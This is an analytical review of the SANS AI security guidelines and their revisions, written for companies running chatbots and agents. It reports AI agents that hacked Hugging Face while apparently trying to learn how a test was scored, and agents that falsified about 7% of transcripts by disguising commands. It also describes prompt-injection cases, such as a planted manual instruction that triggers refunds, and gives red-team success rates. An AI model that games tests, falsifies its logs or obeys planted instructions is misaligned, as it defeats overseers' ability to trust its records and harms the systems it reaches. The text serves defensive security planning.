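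Abugharbia and colleagues list a rise in refusals as a possible sign of tampering, but don't mention a fall. Yet the tampered auditor agent in their example would approve everything, so its refusals would drop. A fall is also harder to detect. A chatbot that normally refuses 2% of requests has about a 13% chance of refusing none in an hour with 100 requests, even if nobody has tampered with it. Instead of relying on the refusal rate, a company could send the chatbot a fixed set of forbidden questions every day and check that it still refuses them.

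Chatbot logs can expose sensitive data. Customers type in addresses and card numbers, and answers to employees may quote confidential passages. Even if an access control list keeps staff documents away from customers, the same log can hold text from both groups' conversations. Version 1.1 of the guidelines warns that audit logs may hold sensitive data. Version 1.3 omits this warning, although it asks companies to record more, including retrieved passages and agents' actions. Access to the log should be at least as restricted as access to the most sensitive document the chatbot can quote.

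Someone also has to act on an alert. SANS bases a training guide on a July 2026 attack by autonomous agents. The guide doesn't name the victim, but it was evidently Hugging Face. The victim's detection software worked, but over a weekend it rated the alerts' severity too low and never paged the person on call.

OpenAI was even slower to detect the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

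### Investigating an incident

Version 1.3 fills part of the gap version 1.1 left on incident response. Abugharbia and colleagues advise companies to keep an audit trail of prompts, retrieved passages, outputs and tool use. They also advise companies to watch for signs of tampering and keep an integrity baseline, a record of the model's proper state for later comparison.

The audit trail has to cover all these stages. If the planted instruction leads the chatbot to pay a refund, a log of only prompts and answers will show a harmless question about a kettle and an unexplained payment. Investigators need a record of the retrieved passages to trace the instruction to the supplier's manual.

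The baseline relies on cryptographic hashes and periodic checks of behaviour. Customers of a hosted model can't hash a file that the provider holds, so they have to repeat the same test questions and compare the answers. Neither method protects the logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making one command appear in place of another. The falsifications were small, but they are a good reason to record an agent's actions in a system that the agent can't reach.

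All of this advice concerns evidence and detection. The passage on incident response doesn't cover containment, such as who may shut down an agent at night or how quickly the company can replace its passwords and keys. In the incident that SANS describes in its guide, the response included replacing every credential and rebuilding a third of the victim's systems.

In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) makes a broader argument for forensics in response to a briefing that three AI risk researchers gave to US senators in September. He writes that a model lying to its operators or breaking out of a sandbox is "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study". He thinks that people trained in evidence should establish the incident's timeline, containment and cost, and that AI laboratories' tests of their models don't yet include enough of this work.

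As a measure of the cost, Lee says METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model) over six days to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. The amount matches METR's own estimate for the whole investigation, but the credits were free. The six days cover only the time three investigators spent at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The reconstruction was also partial. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, left out the earlier incidents and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they said were often unreliable.

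Lee is right that misbehaviour by a model deserves an investigation with preserved evidence, but he separates investigating an incident too sharply from studying a model. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. That would have been hard to establish from a timeline of commands alone, and knowing the agents' aim matters for preventing a repeat. The investigators also included Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers at the briefing whom Lee describes as lacking a career in forensics.

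### Testing and the governance board

Under governance, risk and compliance, Abugharbia and colleagues call for regular tests of the application and, where possible, the model. Version 1.3 adds penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the surrounding systems, such as the vector database.

A company can't substitute a published score for its own tests, because two models can rank differently on different benchmarks. In the coding test without the extra checks, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, another Anthropic model. On a different benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within fifteen attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5.

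The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public competition with more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company that tests a robust model with attacks from a weaker one may therefore overestimate the model's security.

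A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading, so testers should count distinct weaknesses. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that thousands of successes may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The guidelines assign oversight to an AI governance board, or to an existing risk board that takes on AI. In version 1.1, Abugharbia and colleagues want the board to keep reviewing standards and looking for ways to put approved uses of AI into practice. They don't say who should sit on it or whether it can reject a project. A board without that power would be of little use if someone proposed letting an agent that reads email also pay refunds.

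### The case against bans, and for some restrictions

Both versions include the heading "The Biggest Risk of AI Is Not Using AI", but the argument beneath it is narrower. Abugharbia and colleagues reason that employees can easily get around a ban and that useful business software without AI is becoming hard to find. A security team does better to offer approved tools and a policy that steers people towards them. The argument is stronger if one adds that a ban hides AI use from the company, since an employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account leaves no record that the company can check.

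This is plausible, though neither version gives figures on how often employees evade bans. An ineffective ban is a bad control, but that doesn't establish the heading's claim that avoiding AI is riskier than using it.

In version 1.1, Abugharbia and colleagues tried to fill the gap in their argument by predicting that a competitor that uses AI "will likely put you out of business". They offered no evidence for this, and it has little to do with whether a security team can enforce a ban. Version 1.3 rightly omits the sentence but keeps the heading.

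Lee makes a similar argument in *Secure What Is Already Here*, where he writes, "Preventing AI use is not an answer," and compares a ban to never letting a teenager drive. The comparison also supports partial restrictions, since many places limit when new drivers may drive and which passengers they may carry.

Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than a general ban. A company can't watch every employee's phone, but it decides which of its own systems an agent can reach. It can refuse to connect a chatbot to payments, or forbid an AI system to reject job applicants without review. Deep and colleagues go further and would let only trusted staff use AI systems that handle sensitive operations until fixed safeguards are in place. The guidelines themselves advise withholding actions that a model should never take, so their case against bans is best read as a case against banning AI altogether.

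### The table of laws

Version 1.1 includes a table of eight laws and policies with a column for the date of enactment. At least two entries were wrong when SANS published the draft in April 2025. The table lists California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) as enacted in September 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month. It also lists Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump had rescinded in January 2025.

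The table also has smaller faults. It lists the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law on imitating people's voices, as a United States law. Its link for the EU's AI Act leads to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which differs from the law the EU adopted in 2024.

The two main errors probably harmed few readers, because the guidelines are for companies that deploy AI, while SB 1047 was aimed at developers of the largest models and the executive order mostly directed federal agencies. Still, a compliance officer who copied the table would have planned for a law that didn't exist.

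Abugharbia and colleagues removed the table from version 1.3. The EU AI Act is the only law they still name, and they tell readers to follow the "relevant national/regional regulations". That advice won't go out of date, but companies have to work out which laws apply to them.

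## How the guidelines were revised and received

The public repository for version 1.1 was on GitHub, a site where people store code and documents and edit them together, so anyone could have proposed a correction to the table of laws.

### The public review

When Lee summarised version 1.1, he told readers that public comments would open later. They had opened by the time of SANS's *The Future of AI Security Needs Your Voice*, probably around May 2025, since the sample edit in the instructions carries that date. A contributor had to:

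1. Open a GitHub account and copy the text, which SANS kept in Markdown, a plain-text format.
2. Create a branch (a separate line of edits) under a name such as "bromiley-may2025".
3. Edit the text and add any diagrams.
4. Submit a pull request, which asks the owner to accept the changes.
5. Answer comments from SANS, which would then merge the changes it accepted into the official text.

The instructions didn't tell outsiders to first make a copy of the repository, called a fork, under their own account. They needed one because GitHub lets people upload a branch only to a repository they have permission to change. The omission wouldn't have stopped a regular GitHub user, but a lawyer who had spotted a mistake in the table of laws might have given up. SANS corrected the instructions in July.

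SANS Institute set ten rules for contributions. They banned product promotion and required a credible reference for every statement, fact and statistic. Contributors also had to stay within the subject of AI security, hold the rights to what they submitted, and be ready to maintain their additions later. The draft itself did not always meet the standard for references. It gave no source for its claim that a rival using AI "will likely put you out of business."

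There seems to be no public count of how many outside changes SANS accepted. A copy of the repository under another account has only two commits (saved sets of changes), but its owner may have made the copy before anyone contributed.

The review seems to have had little effect, though the evidence is indirect. Version 1.2 still included the rescinded Executive Order 14110 in its table of laws, although readers had had several months to point out the mistake. The list of authors grew only from 21 to 24 between versions 1.1 and 1.3, adding Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, Chris Cochran of SANS, and Manish Kumar Yadav of SAP, which already had two people on the list. SANS had promised contributors recognition, but it may have accepted small corrections without listing the people who sent them.

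### The partnership with OWASP

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, had a more substantial influence on the guidelines. On 1 July 2025, SANS (2025) announced a partnership with OWASP's AI Exchange, an open project that catalogues threats to AI systems and controls against them.

The Exchange contributed two years of work and a text of about 200 pages. SANS contributed version 1.1 of its guidelines and its training courses, which could bring the controls to working security teams. The partners planned to combine the two texts into one free set of controls, arranged in the guidelines' six areas.

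SANS and the OWASP AI Exchange already had ties. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, co-wrote version 1.1 with 20 others, and that draft referred readers to the Exchange for advice on model theft and the supply chain. SANS had also asked GitHub contributors to link to OWASP's AI security guide wherever they mentioned a control.

In the announcement, SANS said the joint material would feed "straight into" ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI, and a European standard to support the EU's AI Act. The Exchange had an official liaison with the bodies that were writing these standards.

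On 16 February, nearly six weeks before SANS released version 1.0 of the guidelines, Van der Veer (2025) told the foundation's board that the Exchange had successfully contributed to both standards. The statement appears in the Exchange's own material, *OWASP's role in standardization*.

A later claim by SANS therefore seems overstated. In a leaflet from autumn 2025, SANS counted more than 70 pages contributed to ISO/IEC 27090 and more than 40 to the European standard as part of its own "AI Security Impact". OWASP's *AI Security Overview* reports that the Exchange contributed 70 pages to the international standard and 50 to the European one. The two organisations are most likely counting the same pages. The leaflet mentions the partnership, and people who worked on both projects may have written some of the text, but SANS doesn't identify a passage in either standard that came from the guidelines.

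ISO/IEC (2026) published the finished international standard on 14 October. It covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. The same commentary criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. The SANS guidelines address these risks a little better, because output checks and drift monitoring can also catch unintended faults, and least privilege limits what an insider can do.

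The European standard, *prEN 18282*, was still a draft in mid-2026. A joint technical committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It went out for formal comment in May, with publication planned for January 2027. If the EU cites the final text in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements, a legal effect that the SANS guidelines do not have.

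A company with a chatbot may still find the guidelines more useful than the draft, which devotes several pages each to poisoned data, poisoned models and misleading inputs, but only about a page to threats specific to generative AI.

### From six areas to eight

SANS had planned the next version for August 2025. Version 1.2 probably appeared around then, since a review of it in the newsletter Resilient Cyber describes two events from the last week of August as recent.

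Version 1.2 added the passage on incident response and forensics. The review lists the same four recommendations as version 1.3, including audit trails and an integrity baseline. It also links the passage to the spread of agents, but doesn't make clear whether version 1.2 already had version 1.3's separate section on agents. Version 1.2 probably also added penetration testing, since a software company's summary of that version mentions it.

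Version 1.3 followed in December 2025, without the word "Draft" that had stood in the titles of versions 1.1 and 1.2. Its cover describes it as "Aligned with OWASP AI Exchange", and the alignment went further than the July announcement had suggested. SANS had expected to fit the joint controls into its own six areas. Instead, Abugharbia and colleagues replaced those areas with eight that follow the Exchange's structure:

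| Area in version 1.3 | Where its contents were in version 1.1 | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional security controls | Access controls; training data and mixed company data (data protection); access to the running model (inference security) | Access control is often part of data protection, and companies can manage both within their existing security system |
| Data minimisation and obfuscation | Sensitive prompts (data protection); much of the rest is new | Leaks matter more when nobody can fully trust the model, and AI allows new ways to disguise data |
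| AI supply chain management | Hosting, public models and critical models (deployment strategies); the AIBOM (governance) | Public models, shared datasets and outside hosting are common |
| Data/model engineering controls | Images, languages and encodings (inference security); most of the rest is new | AI engineers apply these controls while they develop a model |
| Limit model behaviour | Access control lists (deployment strategies); guardrails and limited functions (inference security) | Nobody can fully trust the model |
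| Model input and output handling | Filters and rate limits (inference security); coding tools (deployment strategies); system prompts (governance) | None beyond the general alignment |
| Monitoring | Monitoring; checks on unusual use (inference security) | None; the area remains |
| Governance, risk and compliance | Most of governance, risk and compliance | None; the area remains |

Two of the reasons rest on what version 1.3 calls "zero model trust", the principle that a model cannot be fully trusted and needs controls outside itself. Version 1.1 gave much of the same advice without naming the principle. The name is useful because it makes clear why an access control list and a cap on refunds belong together, since both still work after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

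The new areas also match the way companies divide up work. The appliance company's security team can handle the conventional controls, and whoever buys software for the company can handle the supply chain. If the company doesn't train models, it can skip most of the engineering area. The old "deployment strategies" category grouped contract questions for a hosting provider with the design of a search system.

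Some topics are oddly placed, though. Advice on programmers' AI tools is now under input and output handling, although most of it concerns which supplier sees the company's code. The sections on agents and incident response come at the end, after the advice on governance, and neither is one of the eight listed areas. A reader who works through that list could easily miss that the document covers agents.

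The partnership also changed the sources the guidelines cite. Version 1.1 had footnotes to outside research, including studies of backdoors and of attacks in other languages. Version 1.3 drops them, and its reference lists have more than 30 links, all to the Exchange. This keeps the document short, and the Exchange can update its pages when new research appears. But a reader who doubts a claim now has to look for the evidence on another site, which does not meet the rule SANS set for outside contributors.

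SANS also applied its ban on product promotion loosely. The last page of version 1.3 advertises SANS courses on securing industrial control systems, which have no evident connection to the guidelines.

The partners had promised a single set of controls, but the short SANS document instead links to a much longer OWASP one, which had reached 383 pages by November 2026, according to OWASP's *AI Exchange*. This is probably better for most readers than a merged text, since few security teams would read 383 pages before making their first change.

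Version 1.3 appears to be the latest. In mid-2026, SANS's *Free AI Security Resources* still offered the guidelines and mentioned no newer version. The "living document" went through four versions in ten months, but it seems not to have been revised in the year or so since.

### Reviews, sales pitches and listings

Chris Hughes, who writes Resilient Cyber, wrote the fullest review. He called version 1.2 "a great resource for the community" and particularly liked the line that the biggest risk of AI is not using it. In his view, security teams adopt new technology too late and have to add protection afterwards.

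Hughes's praise wasn't the judgement of an outsider, though that doesn't make it insincere. He said openly that he had worked with many of the contributors, and his review links to an interview he had done with Helen Oakley, one of the authors.

Hughes noted that some of the listed laws were out of date, singling out the rescinded executive order, and version 1.3 dropped the table of laws. He also raised the security of stored credentials, which he found missing from the guidelines. An attacker who finds an agent's password in a badly protected file can act as that agent without prompt injection. Hughes expected the problem to grow as agents came to outnumber employees.

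In version 1.1, Abugharbia and colleagues had already told companies to manage API keys properly and never to write them into an application's code. Hughes might have been expected to improve on this, but version 1.3 is slightly weaker because it keeps the general instruction and omits the warning about code. SANS covered agents' credentials more fully in its 2026 chapter with AWS.

Software companies used the guidelines in their marketing. Helemski (2025) wrote about them on 7 April for PlainID, which sells access-control software. The post includes a good example of the risk, an assistant that queries payroll data while doing an unrelated task for the personnel department. Helemski then calls a central policy engine "the only scalable approach" and offers PlainID's. The guidelines support access control outside the model, but they don't say that a company needs a central engine. The post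 also misnames the fourth control area, inference security, as "Interface Security."

Pomerium, another seller of access software, criticized the text more bluntly, complaining that version 1.2 "opens like every other piece of content" of the past two years. The complaint is fair, since the first sentence includes the claim that AI "continues to revolutionize enterprises". But Pomerium found the advice under the six areas valuable and applied three of the areas to its own product.

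Pomerium presents a passage as a quotation from version 1.2 that makes zero trust, which verifies every request even from inside the network, central to a company's strategy. Version 1.1 had only suggested that companies moving to zero trust should include AI. Either SANS strengthened the wording in version 1.2 or Pomerium changed it when quoting. Version 1.3 contains neither passage.

Pomerium also argues that most governance frameworks describe what should happen but leave gaps in enforcement. Pomerium sells enforcement, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the criticism is true of the guidelines, which often recommend only that readers "consider" a control.

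ORISE, a US government-linked institute for science education, also recommends the guidelines on its website. Its page *SANS Institute* describes them as a "plain-language security framework" and credits the OWASP partnership, but still lists six areas. The page recommends the guidelines to teachers and students, which doesn't show whether companies follow them.

There seems to be no published figure for how many organisations use the guidelines, and no study of whether those organisations have fewer or less serious incidents. There also seems to be no detailed critique by anyone with no ties to the authors and no product to sell.

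The guidelines' effect would be hard to measure as currently written. To test "consider rate limiting", for example, someone would first have to decide what limit counts as a pass. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue links frameworks to pass-or-fail tests, but its entry *SANS / Critical AI Security Guidelines* lists no risks, controls or tests.

### Too many frameworks, and no order of priority

SANS published two more frameworks after the July 2025 announcement, in which Lee said that defenders "do not need another framework" and needed something they could use immediately.

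The first, SANS's *Own AI Securely* (2025), also called the Secure AI Blueprint, came ten weeks later. It sets out what SANS calls a "three-track framework" of protecting AI systems, using AI for security work, and governing its use. It presents the guidelines' six areas as the basis of all three tracks. Version 1.3 of the guidelines replaced those areas three months later.

By spring 2026 SANS was treating the number of AI security frameworks as a problem. On 21 April it helped found MOSAIC, a group that coordinates organisations writing AI security guidance. The OWASP AI Exchange convened the founding meeting, and the other founders include NIST and the Center for Internet Security (CIS). In SANS's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), Lee said that conflicting guidance was slowing defenders down and that SANS students got different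 answers when they asked which framework to follow. CIS also complained that frameworks often conflict, according to MOSAIC's *News & announcements*.

The complaint that there are too many frameworks is believable, but the figures SANS offered don't support it. SANS cited a survey in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Those figures concern skills, which a team could lack even if there were only one framework.

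MOSAIC's members want common definitions of terms such as "safety" and "risk", and the Exchange has contributed a shared index that links related controls across standards. A company that has adopted one framework could use the index to find the matching advice in another. Van der Veer said that the group's job was "not to build another framework".

CIS published three guides the day before MOSAIC took shape. It wrote them with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, to cover LLMs, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools (CIS, 2026). The guides compete with the SANS guidelines for the same readers and have the advantage of extending the CIS Controls, a general security list that many companies already follow. CIS also says their recommendations are prioritised.

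Three weeks after MOSAIC's founding, SANS (2026) released its AI Security Maturity Model, which Cochran wrote with advice from practitioners. It describes five stages, from "Unaware / Ad Hoc" to "Optimizing / Adaptive", and the steps for moving an organisation from each stage to the next. Cochran said that over the past year security leaders had read the global standards and "still did not know what to do on Monday morning".

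Lee named the standards he had in mind: NIST's framework, the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) and OWASP. "None of them tell a CISO [chief information security officer] what to do first," he said. Ten months earlier, he had presented the OWASP partnership as the thing defenders could use immediately.

Lee didn't include the SANS guidelines in that list, but the criticism applies to them as well. Neither version 1.1 nor version 1.3 ranks its controls, and both give a digital lock on the model file about the same weight as a filter on the model's answers. A list of controls doesn't set an order for adopting them, so SANS had good reason to write the maturity model, but adding the order to the guidelines would have been more useful. The announcement of the maturity model doesn't mention the guidelines or explain how its eight areas, three tracks and five stages fit together.

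The model has a good rule against exaggeration. A 30-person company that can prove it has reached the second stage counts as more secure than a large one that claims the third without documents. Such evidence is easier to check than a claim, though a company can also document weak controls thoroughly.

Another part of the model, the "Principle of Least Agency", is the counterpart of least privilege for agents. Cochran presents it as guidance that practitioners couldn't find anywhere else, but version 1.1 already told companies to limit each agent to the functions its task requires.

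The appliance company could reasonably base its priorities on zero model trust. It could first filter passages by the customer's permissions and enforce the refund rules in ordinary software, because these controls hold even if an attacker has taken over the model. It could then record what the chatbot reads and does, so that staff can trace a failure. Prompt rules and model-based filters would come last, because they are the controls most likely to fail under deliberate attack.
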